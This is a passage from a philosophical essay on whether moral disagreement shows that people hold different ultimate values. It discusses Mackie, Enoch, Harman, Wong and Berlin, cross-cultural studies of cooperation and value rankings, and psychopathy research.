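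Philippa Foot argued that the meanings of moral words also limit moral disagreement, since not anything could count as courage or another virtue. But if courage means facing difficulty for some good, a warrior and a pacifist can both value it while admiring different acts. If it means steadiness in battle, they can agree about who has it, but the pacifist will deny that it is worth having.

A relativist can accept that acts have different meanings in different cultures. David Velleman claims that communities construct different kinds of action, so they have no common set of acts to disagree about. He still thinks their moralities are incompatible and that each is valid only locally. Duncker could point to a single principle behind the changed verdicts on lending at interest, but other cases may have no such principle, so a defender of the shared core has to show there is one.

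### Mackie's argument from relativity

J. L. Mackie started from the variety of moral codes as a whole and asked what would explain it. His argument from relativity, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), is an inference to the best explanation, which means reasoning from something observed to the hypothesis that would best account for it. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

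1. People disagree deeply and widely about morality, both between cultures and periods and within them.
2. The best explanation is that their moral opinions reflect their cultures, perspectives or ways of life, and do not reflect an independent moral reality with varying success.
3. So that is probably what moral opinions reflect.

The second step compares two hypotheses. A realist who thinks there is one moral truth has to say that most societies' perceptions of it were, in Mackie's words, "seriously inadequate and badly distorted". Mackie thought it simpler to suppose that people approve of the way they already live. His hypothesis also explains why differences in moral codes match local customs of marriage and property so well. There would be no obvious reason for this match if the codes were distorted perceptions of a single truth.

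Mackie argued against moral realism, and his conclusion is compatible with a shared core of values. Two societies with the same ultimate ends may live differently because their conditions differ, and their moral codes would then reflect their different ways of life. His argument counts against a shared core only if people come to value their way of life for its own sake. For example, a herder may cultivate a reputation for toughness because thieves could easily take his animals. If his grandchildren work in offices and still think that a man must answer an insult with his fists, what began as a means has become an end. Researchers who study "cultures of honour" believe that something like this happened in the American South.

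### How realists explain disagreement

Although Enoch is a realist, he thinks it "overwhelmingly unlikely" that agreement on the facts would end all moral disagreement. He caricatures the opposing view as the hope that a Nazi would join the human rights movement once he learned the physiology of pain and that it applies to Jews too. He therefore agrees with Mackie, against Boyd, that a good deal of moral disagreement is not about facts.

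Enoch denies that such disagreement is hard to explain. Moral questions are complicated, and people reason badly and are manipulated by others. Many cannot imagine another person's position, or don't want to. Enoch gives most weight to self-interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger, for example, think that morality requires us to donate nearly all of our money to fight famine, and that refusing makes us corrupt. Enoch does not say they are right, but if they are, it is unsurprising that almost everyone disagrees, since anyone who agreed would have to give up nearly everything they own or admit to being horrendous.

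Like Nagel and Shafer-Landau, Enoch uses self-interest to explain why people disagree more about morality than about mathematics. Disagreement about science is more common when people have something at stake in the question, as some creationists do in biology. Moral opinions also tend to follow interests. Enoch says it would be surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong while the North defended it, or if the rich favoured socialism and the poor libertarianism. He explains Mackie's pattern the same way. People have an interest in keeping their way of life, so they have a motive for approving of it.

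Self-interest explains the moral opinions of slaveholders better than those of the Hopi, who gained little from their children's games with birds. A relativist can also accept that interests shape moral opinions and add that they shape moral truth. Enoch admits this. He argues only that disagreement does little to refute realism, not that it proves realism.

He adds that how much the argument should move someone depends on how plausible they found realism beforehand. Probability theory makes this precise. Let R be the hypothesis that there is one moral truth and D the disagreement we observe. Then

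P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / [P(D | R) × P(R) + P(D | not R) × P(not R)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that D has a probability of 0.9 if moral codes merely reflect ways of life, and 0.6 if realism is true and distortion is common. Someone with a confidence of 0.5 in realism should then lower it to 0.4, and someone at 0.9 should lower it to about 0.86. If distortion were rare, so that D had a probability of only 0.1 under realism, the same two people should lower their confidence to 0.1 and 0.5. Realists therefore have good reason to emphasise how common distortion is.

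### The cost to moral knowledge

If distortion easily explains other people's moral beliefs, it becomes harder to trust one's own. A realist can still say that moral facts exist even though nobody's beliefs reflect them, but Enoch regards this as a last resort because it amounts to the most radical scepticism.

*Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* argues that anyone who claims moral knowledge despite widespread disagreement has to explain why their opponents went wrong when they did not. In one of its examples, Suzy sees a stick in an aquarium and believes that it is bent, trusting her belief because human eyesight is reliable. If one person in a thousand says that the stick is straight, she can ignore him, since even a reliable process sometimes fails. But if 10,000 people with normal eyesight say that it is straight, she can no longer rely on eyesight, because theirs has led them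 to the opposite belief. She has to find a difference between their situation and hers that makes her belief more trustworthy than theirs.

The same problem arises for someone who claims to know by reason that slavery is wrong. People in slaveholding societies could reason too, so reason alone cannot explain why they failed to see it. Some realists suggest that immoral societies are unstable and that societies with truer moral beliefs tend to replace them, but brutal and unequal civilisations lasted for thousands of years. Self-interest may explain the slaveholder's error, but it may also explain the view of an opponent whose society no longer profits from slavery, since that person loses nothing by condemning it.

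Sarah McGrath, in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), argued that our controversial moral beliefs do not amount to knowledge. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have no such independent check on whose moral judgement is good. When two people who seem equally thoughtful disagree about a moral question, neither may have grounds for thinking that the mistake is the other's. Her argument challenges claims to moral knowledge but leaves open which moral facts exist.

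Giving up realism also has a drawback. If moral truth depends on people's own attitudes, it is easier to explain how people could know it, but many defenders of slavery may then have been as reliable about morality as its critics.

### Harman on what "ought" presupposes

Gilbert Harman arrived at relativism by asking which people a moral demand can apply to. He focused on what he called inner judgements, such as the judgement that a person morally ought to do something. He held that such a judgement implies that the person has reasons that would motivate them to do it. In his view, being rational is not enough to give someone those reasons, because they depend on desires or intentions that some people lack.

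In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Harman imagined a contented employee of a criminal organisation who grew up respecting its members and despising everyone else. His next assignment is to kill a bank manager. Other people can call the murder terrible, treat him as an enemy and try to stop him. But Harman thought it odd to say that the man ought not to do it, because nothing he cares about gives him a reason to refuse.

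Harman thought the relevant reasons usually come from an implicit agreement, in which each person intends to act in certain ways on the understanding that others will too. An act may be wrong relative to one agreement and right relative to another. As evidence, he pointed out that most people think the duty not to harm others is stronger than the duty to help them. Rich and poor both gain from an agreement not to harm one another, but under an agreement to help one another, the rich would give more than they received. A compromise between them would produce a strong rule against harm and a weaker rule about help.

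Many philosophers, including some relativists such as David Wong, reject Harman's premise and think a moral judgement can apply to people whether or not they have any motive to obey it. Even someone who accepts the premise has to decide whether only the killer's present motives count. Enoch states a version in which a person ought to do something only if they are motivated to do it or would be "under suitable conditions". On this version, if the killer would care about the bank manager once he saw through the contempt he grew up with, he has the reason that Harman's "ought" requires. A similar argument applies to Yudkowsky's psychopath, who would take a pill to cure his condition, but not to one who understood everything and still refused the pill.

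Harman's relativism therefore depends on people having different ends, but does not prove that they do. On Enoch's statement of the view, if nearly everyone would share some value after correction, a moral "ought" based on that value could apply to nearly everyone.

### Different temperaments, different ends

Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) criticizes Yudkowsky's argument from common biology and suggests one way such differences could arise. Sotala accepts that evolution has probably not had time to give some humans complex mental machinery that others lack, but argues that simpler differences can still produce a wide range of personalities. For example, sheepdogs and guard dogs have almost the same machinery, inherited from the same ancestors, but behave very differently because breeders have changed the strength of particular tendencies.

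Differences in temperament could lead people to have different ends. One sister might delight in new things while another is easily frightened. The first may come to value adventure for its own sake, and the second may come to value security for its own sake. Both could accurately describe what a year at sea would be like, including the chance of drowning, and still disagree about whether it would make a life better. More information about the sea would not resolve their disagreement, since neither is mistaken about it.

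The sisters need not disagree morally, however, because the timid one may find adventure unpleasant without thinking it wrong. Temperament produces moral disagreement only when it affects people's views about what others should do or how much others matter. A person who feels strong sympathy for strangers may think that a country should admit refugees at some cost to itself, and a person who feels little may disagree. Even then, the disagreement may come from a factual error. An anxious person may oppose admitting refugees because anxiety leads them to overestimate the danger, and better information might change their mind.

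Jesse Prinz goes further and concludes from differences in feeling that the truth of a moral judgement can depend on who makes it. He argues, partly from research linking moral judgements with emotions, that an act is right only if some observer feels approval of it and wrong only if some observer feels disapproval. If two people have opposite feelings about an act, one can truly say that it is right and the other can truly say that it is wrong. Critics deny that right and wrong depend on feelings in this way, and without that premise, differences in feeling are evidence only about what people value.

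People with the same psychology can also have opposed ends. When two nations despise each other, people in both may share the same tendency to favour their own side, which Yudkowsky would count as evidence of a common human nature. But citizens of each nation want their own to win, and no fact about the war need change that. Whether they share a value therefore depends on whether their partiality is something to correct.

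### What has to survive correction

A disagreement shows that people's ultimate ends differ only if it remains after correcting for false beliefs, rationalisation and self-interest, and if both sides understand the act in the same way. Differences in customs, moral judgments and temperament are not enough. Brandt checked some of the Hopi's factual beliefs, but he could not check everything else.

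Each side tends to ask the other for proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the burden on realists who predict that people would change their minds if they were vividly aware of the facts. John Doris, Stephen Stich and Alexandra Plakias claim that the usual realist explanations fail for certain disagreements between cultures. Fitzpatrick (2014) examines this claim in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*. But even if the burden does fall on realists, their failure to meet it would not show that people's ends differ.

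The amount of evidence needed also depends on the conclusion. A single lasting disagreement would establish descriptive relativism in its weakest form, but it would not refute a shared core, because people could disagree forever about how to treat birds and still all value their children's lives. A few unusual individuals, such as Sharon Street's imaginary eccentrics, who reason perfectly and keep bizarre ends, would not refute it either. Core values need to be shared only by nearly everyone, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can specify exactly how much dissent is too much. To show that there is no shared core at all, a relativist would have to consider each value that people seem to have in common and find a sizeable group who would not hold it after correction.

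## The case that people share values but weigh them differently

People can share a core of values and still disagree fundamentally, as Ann and Carl did over the dam. According to a third view of moral diversity, most lasting disagreements are like theirs. On this view, nearly everyone has the same terminal values, but people rank them differently and would still do so if all their beliefs were true.

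Anyone who holds this view has to show that people share the same values and would still rank them differently after correction. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on the first claim and much less on the second.

### Wong's limits on what a morality can be

David Wong worked out a philosophical version of the view in *Natural Moralities* (2006) and returned to it in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023). He starts from what moralities are for. They help people live together by regulating conflicts and encouraging cooperation. They also help each person order their own conflicting motives by offering ideals of character and of a worthwhile life.

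These functions, together with facts about human psychology, rule out many possible moralities. Few people will keep helping others who never help them in return, so an adequate morality needs some norm of reciprocity. It can't require people to ignore their own interests or let them ignore everyone else's. Wong also holds that a morality must be justifiable to the people who live under it without relying on falsehoods. A slave society that defends itself by claiming that some people are slaves by nature fails this test. He thinks an adequate morality must also encourage people to stay on decent terms with those they disagree with, because serious moral disagreement arises in every society.

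More than one kind of morality can keep a society working. In a relationship-centred morality, such as Confucianism, a person's main duties come from being someone's child, parent or neighbour, and the good of the life these people share matters more than any one person's claims. In a rights-centred morality, individuals have claims that the community may not override for its own benefit. Suppose a young woman has a place at a distant university, but her family needs her at home to look after her grandfather. A relationship-centred morality may require her to stay, and a rights-centred one will probably let her go. The first can leave her too little freedom, the second can leave her grandfather with nobody to look after him, and the functions of morality don't determine which of these harms is worse.

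Wong thinks that people on each side can understand the other. He calls it "moral ambivalence" when someone sees why reasonable and well-informed people rank the values differently, and becomes less sure that their own ranking is the only right one. He takes this as evidence that no single ranking is correct. The evidence seems weak, because jurors can also feel torn about whether a defendant is guilty, even though there is a fact about whether the defendant did it.

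The ban on falsehoods is also harder to derive from the functions of morality than the need for reciprocity, since societies have cooperated for centuries under moralities that rested on false beliefs about birth and rank. A critic could say that Wong has added a value of his own, one that already favours the rights-centred side. Without the ban, though, his limits would exclude very little of what people have practised.

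### Berlin on values without a common measure

Isaiah Berlin reached a similar position through the history of ideas. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he recalled how reading Machiavelli had shaken his belief that all true values must fit together. Machiavelli had argued that the qualities that keep a republic strong, such as boldness and a readiness to use force, cannot be combined with Christian humility and forgiveness. Berlin came to think that many human values conflict in this way, even in principle. For example, complete liberty for the strong leaves little for the weak, and strict justice leaves no room for mercy. He also did not think there was a common measure of how much mercy a given amount of justice is worth.

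Berlin denied that this made him a relativist. When one person prefers coffee and another champagne, he wrote, there is nothing more to discuss. But a modern reader who would hate to live as one of Homer's warriors can still work out what made that life seem good. Berlin believed that the number of values human beings can pursue is limited, and that people can recognise an unfamiliar value as one they might have lived by.

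If Berlin is right, the dam model is too simple. Ann counts a life as worth ten displaced families, which assumes a rate of exchange between them. Philosophers have argued that such rates sometimes don't exist. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who depended on him, and leaving to join the Free French forces. Suppose the student judges neither choice to be better. If the two had exactly equal value, any small improvement to one should make him prefer it. But if he learned that his mother's flat would be slightly warmer, he would be as torn as before. So the two choices don't seem to be equal, although neither is better. A sceptic can reply that the student does have a rate of exchange but doesn't know it precisely, so a warmer flat is too small a gain to overcome his uncertainty.

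If the argument is right, two students in this position could choose differently even if they had the same beliefs and cared equally about their mothers and their country. Their choices would not show that either had made a factual error, or that they had a stable difference in how they weighed family and country.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Wong and Berlin both assume that the values people rank differently are common to humanity. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested a version of this assumption. Rachels had argued that some rules are necessary for any society. Curry and colleagues wanted to predict which behaviours people would approve of and check the prediction against the anthropological record.

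One theory is that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, meaning situations in which everyone can gain if people act in the right way. For example, two hunters who fight over a deer may both get hurt, but they can avoid the fight if both accept that the deer belongs to whoever had it first. Respecting possession is therefore a way of cooperating, and the theory predicts that people will call it good. It predicts the same about helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors and dividing disputed resources.

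Curry and his co-authors searched the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, for material about ethics in 60 societies. The societies came from a sample that anthropologists had designed to cover every region of the world and to avoid including many closely related cultures. The searches produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all and noted whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. An independent coder who did not know the hypothesis then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that had seemed relevant. After the three resolved their disagreements, they had 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was described as good.

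| Behaviour | Favourable observations | Societies with a favourable observation |
|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 72% |
| Being brave | 101 | 53% |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 58% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 15% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% |

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a person for stealing openly because it showed he was not afraid of the owner. Seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

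Curry wrote in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2019) that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code", but the data support a narrower claim. None of the 60 societies generally condemned any of the seven behaviours, though the average society had evidence of approval for only 4.4 of them. Curry and his colleagues reasonably attribute much of this shortfall to gaps in the ethnographies, since they found more of the seven in societies that had more paragraphs in the archive.

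The coding was also generous, since a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Before discussion, the coders agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For dividing resources, kappa was only 0.14, because the independent coder had included every kind of sharing. But the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph expressed approval at all, never about whether it expressed approval or condemnation, so the near-absence of condemnation looks reliable.

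A bigger problem is that the categories are broad. The category for reciprocity includes both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises, so a society that admires vengeance and one that admires forgiveness would both count as valuing reciprocity. The category for fairness includes both dividing things equally and dividing them according to effort, and many people who argue about fairness disagree about which of these is fair. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, commenting on Curry and colleagues, described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work and the other thought equal shares fairer, but both would have counted as approving of fairness.

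### What the seven leave out

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in another comment published with the study, objected that much of morality isn't about cooperation. People everywhere care about sex and about how others treat the dead, and he doubted that anyone outraged by a man who has sex with a pig is upset because the man is a bad cooperator. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticises the theory for neglecting disgust and ideas of purity. Curry and his colleagues answered that sexual morality may consist of rules for cooperating about sex, such as rules against infidelity, but they agreed that this hadn't yet been shown.

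Bloom's candidate for the core of morality was a rule against hitting people. He wrote that a stranger who punched someone in any community in the world would have a lot to answer for, and that even the youngest babies psychologists can test think such acts are wrong. The evidence from babies has since become weaker. In the best-known experiments, infants watched one character help a climber up a hill and another push the climber down, and most then reached for the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a joint replication by many laboratories, found evidence against such a preference. The preference may be weaker than earlier studies suggested, appear later in childhood or not exist.

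In their reply to Bloom, Curry and his colleagues denied that harming people is a basic moral wrong. Their theory predicts that people will condemn harm that damages cooperation, approve of harm that protects it, such as punishment, and regard harm as morally neutral in some conflicts between groups. If that is correct, the common code contains no general rule against hurting strangers, though many people who hope for a shared core would want one.

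### Counting moral words in 256 societies

Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry later extended the work to the whole archive in *Moral universals* (2024). They listed words that tend to appear when people discuss each of the seven behaviours, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and used a computer to count them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies. The words appeared in every region, and their frequency varied little between regions. Region accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in any category, and the way people made their living for about 2%.

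This is weaker evidence than the larger number of societies suggests. Alfano and colleagues point out that a word count doesn't show whether a society thinks helping one's family is good or bad. For example, the passage in Matthew's gospel where Jesus says he has come to set a man against his father would score highly for family. The program also wrongly flagged many paragraphs. Human coders had found approval of helping family in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs from the original 60 societies, while the program flagged 579, 469 of them incorrectly. It classified about 80% of the paragraphs correctly, but marking every paragraph "no" would have been correct for 94%.

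The passages they read for themselves are more informative. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and their heroes are healers. Several peoples admired certain thefts. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and on the island of Wogeo relatives laughed when boys robbed another village's gardens. Alfano and his co-authors think such cases mostly show values competing, with courage outweighing respect for property. That may be true of the thefts, but the !Kung don't seem to have given up fighting for the sake of another value, though they could still admire other kinds of courage.

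If any disapproval of one kind of cooperation can count as a preference for another, it is hard to say what would refute the theory. Bloom raised this problem too, citing utilitarians who deny that relatives have any special claim and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and his colleagues called such people outliers, and noted that their survey had looked for societies with such views and found none.

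Other attempts to list the basic parts of morality have also had mixed results outside industrial societies. Moral foundations theory, a rival account, divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Unearthing the Foundations* reports a test of the theory among Hadza hunter-gatherers, Datoga herders and Iraqw farmers and herders, using pictures because many participants could not read well. Their answers did not consistently fall into the five groups. The populations also differed in how sensitive they were to each kind of violation, with the Hadza and Datoga more sensitive to violations of purity. These results suggest that researchers have not yet found a list that fits everyone, though they don't show that any of these peoples lacks a value.

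### How nations rank their values

None of these studies measured how people rank their values. Curry and his colleagues admitted that they could not measure this, but their impression was that societies ranked values differently. Some seemed to put family before the group, while others put the group first. In some, the duty to take revenge seemed overwhelming, while in others the wish to keep the peace outweighed it.

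Surveys suggest that people in different countries rank values similarly. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi used a questionnaire in which people rate how important each value is "as a guiding principle in my life". Schwartz groups the answers into ten types of value. In representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, people on average rated benevolence, self-direction and universalism highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. Samples of teachers from 56 nations and students from 54 gave similar results. Schwartz and Bardi combined the rankings into a single hierarchy, and the rankings in 83% of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.80 with it.

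A correlation of 0.80 leaves room for important differences between nations, although it seems at first to contradict the third view by suggesting that they share a ranking as well as a list. If two nations ranked the ten values identically except that the first and fifth were swapped, their rank correlation would still be 0.81. In Schwartz's categories, the most contested choice is also between values that nearly everyone rates highly. He defines benevolence as concern for the people one is close to, and universalism as concern for all people and for nature. Someone can rate both as very important and not know which to follow when they conflict.

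Surveys can also hide differences. People often judge how much they value something by comparing themselves with those around them, so an averagely obedient person in a very obedient country may give obedience the same rating as an averagely obedient person in a rebellious one. People can also mean different things by the same word, as Ragsdale found when he asked them what they meant by "equality".

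Paul Hanel, Gregory Maio and Antony Manstead made a stronger case for similarity in *A New Way to Look at the Data* (2019). Psychologists usually report the difference between two groups' averages, but Hanel and his colleagues measured how much the groups' answers overlap. Using data from 86,272 people, they compared groups by nation, religion, gender, age, education and income on 22 measures, including values and moral attitudes. On average, the groups were more than 90% similar.

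A standard formula shows what a figure of this size can mean. If two groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, and their averages are d standard deviations apart, then

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An overlap of 90% corresponds to a d of about 0.25. Suppose that people join a protest only if they care about an issue by at least one standard deviation more than the average person in the less concerned group. Then 16% of that group will join, and 23% of the other. At two standard deviations, the figures are 2.3% and 4.0%. Groups with very similar values can therefore produce noticeably different numbers of committed people.

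A high overlap shows only that nationality or religion explains little of the variation. Two countries would overlap completely if half the people in each cared greatly about strangers and the other half didn't care at all. So these findings count against dividing the world into relationship-centred and rights-centred nations, but they don't show how much neighbours differ. Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018) looked at individuals. Spencer Greenberg, who ran the study, asked people whether they valued each of 60 things for its own sake, only for what it led to, or not at all. Of the 215 participants who showed they understood the question, 77% said they valued their own happiness for its own sake, so not everybody claimed even this very popular value. Many participants came from Facebook posts, including one in a group for effective altruists,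 so the percentage may not apply to people in general. Greenberg also warned that people find it hard to identify what they value for its own sake.

### The father who stole a sheep

People can approve of the same values but rank them differently, and this is clearest when loyalty to family conflicts with fairness to others. In his comment on the 60-society study, Wong cited a case from the *Analects* in which Confucius says that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Antigone faces a similar choice in Sophocles' play when King Creon forbids her to bury her brother because he was a traitor.

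Suppose two villages both value loyalty to family and fairness to neighbours, and in each a son keeps quiet about his father's theft of a neighbour's sheep. His silence does one unit of good for his father and one unit of harm to the sheep's owner. The first village gives loyalty a weight of 3 and fairness a weight of 1, so it scores his silence 3 − 1 = +2 and praises him. The second reverses the weights, so it scores his silence 1 − 3 = −2 and blames him. Yet an ethnographer in either village could truthfully write that people there value family and respect property. Curry and colleagues would have recorded the same two favourable observations for both villages, because their method could detect whether a weight was positive but not how large it was.

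Apart from the Chuuk case, 18 passages described a conflict between two of the seven values, nine of them between family and group. The passages presented both values as good, so they didn't count as evidence against either.

A survey by the management researchers Fons Trompenaars and Charles Hampden-Turner, reported in *Riding the Waves of Culture*, suggests that the weights differ a great deal between countries. They asked people, mostly in business, to imagine riding in a car with a close friend who was speeding and hit a pedestrian. The friend's lawyer says the friend will avoid serious consequences if the passenger testifies that he was driving at the legal speed. More than 90% of respondents in Switzerland, Canada and the United States put their duty to tell the truth first, compared with fewer than 40% in Venezuela and South Korea.

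This looks like strong evidence that people rank values differently, but their beliefs could explain part of it. Someone who expects the courts to be corrupt or the sentence to be cruel may lie to prevent an injustice. Beliefs could also matter in the Confucian case. The *Analects* describes devotion to parents as the root of good conduct in general, so a Confucian might expect a son who informs on his father to become a worse neighbour too. If so, Confucians value family loyalty partly for its effects on other conduct. Curry and his colleagues expect rankings to depend on which kinds of cooperation are useful in a society. Where only relatives will help a person who falls ill, it makes sense to put relatives first. The third view requires some of the difference to remain even if the two villages faced the same conditions and held the same beliefs about them, and nobody has shown this in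 the sheep case.

How people rank values can also depend on whom they think those values protect. In the 60-society study, the category for respecting property covered not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that forbade theft within the group but allowed it from outsiders would qualify. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people tended to judge a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago. Even in a single society, relationships affect which moral problems people face. According to *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, the most common dilemmas concern what people owe to those they have a relationship with, and the kinds of dilemma vary widely depending on whom a person is dealing with.

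### Alexander on rules that harden into values

Scott Alexander argued in 2018 that people's principles summarise their feelings badly. In a second essay that year, *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex, he proposed that people start with similar heuristics, or rules of thumb, and come to differ in their values because they let these harden to different degrees.

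Punishment illustrates the four stages Alexander described. First, a person could calculate which penalties would best deter crime. Few people can do this, so the second stage is a substitute provided by evolution and culture, anger at wrongdoers. Third, the anger is so compelling that people explain it by a quality in the world, justice, which a crime throws out of balance. Finally, some people come to value justice in itself, and want wrongdoers to suffer whether or not it prevents any crime. Alexander thought that sexual purity might similarly have begun as protection against disease, and the love of nature as a preference for places with food and water.

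In Alexander's account, people who disagree have settled at different stages. Those with relaxed views about sex use condoms, get tested and ignore purity. Religious conservatives understand the biology just as well, but they think purity matters for other reasons, or for its own sake. Alexander himself knew he couldn't catch HIV by touching dried blood on a chair, but he would still have been reluctant to touch it. People with a stronger sense of purity therefore seemed to him to have the same instinct, greatly magnified.

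The definition of a terminal value suggests a way to tell whether a difference of this kind is one of belief or of value. Suppose a woman condemns casual sex, and a doctor convinces her that the diseases she worries about are now easy to prevent. If she stops condemning it, her objection was instrumental. If she fully accepts what the doctor says and still objects, she values purity for its own sake, at least as far as disease is concerned. This is true even if her ancestors acquired the rule as protection against syphilis, because an end can begin as a means. Some of the differences Alexander describes are therefore differences in terminal values, although he wrote the essay to make such differences seem less fundamental. Some of Greenberg's participants said they valued punishing wrongdoers for its own sake, and conservatives were more likely to say so than liberals.

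Alexander saw that a value's history alone can't discredit it. In a dialogue in the essay, one man wants murderers to suffer, and another considers that desire an obsolete rule of thumb. The first replies that the other's love of Yellowstone National Park is obsolete in the same way, since nobody needs that feeling to find elk to eat. Alexander added that concern for everyone's happiness may have begun as a way of earning help and status. If it did, anyone who dismisses the desire to punish because of its origins would have to dismiss that concern too.

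Alexander thought that many people have no fixed position. They move between stages, so someone who believes that criminals deserve to suffer will often also overestimate how well prison deters crime. Experience can also change a person's position, as when his usually forgiving great-grandmother became more vengeful after someone close to her was murdered. People may also differ because they picture different things. In studies he described, conservatives showed more respect for authority when the word made people think of police officers, but liberals were much more willing to say that people should obey the leaders of an environmental organisation. Alexander called these studies questionable, but they fit Duncker's point that two groups may be judging different things.

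The essay *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?* goes further and argues that most such differences are factual. Its main example is a pair of polls taken before an American attack on Iran. In one, only 23% of Republicans favoured an attack. In the other, which attached a condition about Iran's nuclear programme, only 27% opposed it. The essay suggests that someone who says foreign aid is wrong may really have a long list of conditions under which they would approve of it, such as corrupt officials not taking the money. But it concedes that people's resistance to revising their views starts to look like a value itself. The polls show that many voters cared about a fact, but not that those voters gave the lives of Iranians the same weight as their opponents did.

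Alexander's first commenter objected that his theory assumes everyone wants the same things underneath. The commenter asked readers to imagine that a communist's, a libertarian's or a devout Muslim's ideal society already existed and worked exactly as its supporters promise. Anyone who still wouldn't want to live there can't be objecting to the methods or doubting that they would work. Another reader replied that these societies would work only if human beings were very different, so the question was like asking whether you would enjoy being a cow. That reply is fair for a communist utopia, which may need unusually selfless people, but it is less convincing for religious communities, because many people already live happily in strict ones that others would find unbearable.

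### People with psychopathic traits

If some people care only about themselves, no value that concerns others is literally universal. The most obvious candidates are people with psychopathic traits, a combination of callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation of others and impulsive behaviour. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021), combined earlier studies and estimated that 4.5% of adults, or about one in 22, have psychopathy. The estimate fell to 1.2%, or about one in 83, when they counted only studies that used the most widely accepted clinical checklist. Either figure is compatible with a core that "nearly all" humans share, though the higher one is a much more significant exception.

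Tests of moral judgement don't clearly distinguish psychopathic people from others. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked psychopathic and other patients in British secure hospitals about acts such as hitting a child and talking in class. Most people think that hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it, but that talking would not be. The psychopathic patients tended to say that both would still be wrong, perhaps to show the staff how well they had reformed. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this incentive in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012) by telling prisoners how many of the acts on a list most people would consider wrong even without a rule against them, then asking them to pick out those acts. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest.

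A person can know what others call wrong without caring about it, just as an anthropologist can describe a taboo that she doesn't observe. So a prisoner who correctly identifies what others call wrong may not share the value behind that judgment. The same caution applies to ethnographies, which mostly record what people in a society call good.

A defender of the third view could say that psychopathic people have the usual values but give other people's welfare very little weight. Psychopathic traits do vary by degree, and many people have some of them. But a man who would let a stranger drown to keep his shoes dry might still give the stranger's life a weight slightly above zero, and it would be strange to say that he and a rescuer share a value and only rank it differently. If any weight above zero is enough, showing that people share values is easy and means little. Defenders could require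 a larger weight, but they would have to say how large, and neither Wong's limits nor the seven kinds of cooperation provide a number.

Leaving psychopathic people out because they have a disorder runs into Virge's objection to Yudkowsky, that any core is universal if it excludes everyone who lacks it. A better reason would be that they make mistakes, and many of them do, for example by acting on impulse and ruining their own plans. But correcting those mistakes would make them more prudent without making them care about anyone else. Asking a psychopathic man to judge as an impartial spectator wouldn't help either, because he may be just as indifferent to a drowning stranger when a rescue wouldn't ruin his own shoes.

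## Whether factual beliefs produce moral judgements or defend them

A factual error explains a moral judgement only if the false belief came before the judgement. This was true of the first Ben, who opposed the dam because he expected it to save few lives, but not of the second, who chose a low estimate of the lives it would save because he already disliked the dam. Both men would have given the same reason if asked why they opposed it.

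Realists who expect agreement on the facts to end most moral disagreement assume that most people are like the first Ben. Smyth (2019) argues in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* that most people are not. He thinks error explanations fail for nearly all the disagreements that should trouble a realist, such as those with whole societies that accepted cruelty or denied that people are equals. An error explanation has to cite a belief that really is nonmoral and show that it produced the verdict, and Smyth thinks most fail at one of these steps.

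### Words that already carry a verdict

"Person" has the same problem as "fully human". Smyth calls *person* a covertly moral concept, meaning one that looks like a description but marks what matters morally. Both sides in the dispute over abortion agree that it is seriously wrong to kill a person, but they disagree about whether a fetus is one. If that is already a moral disagreement, it can't explain why they disagree morally about abortion.

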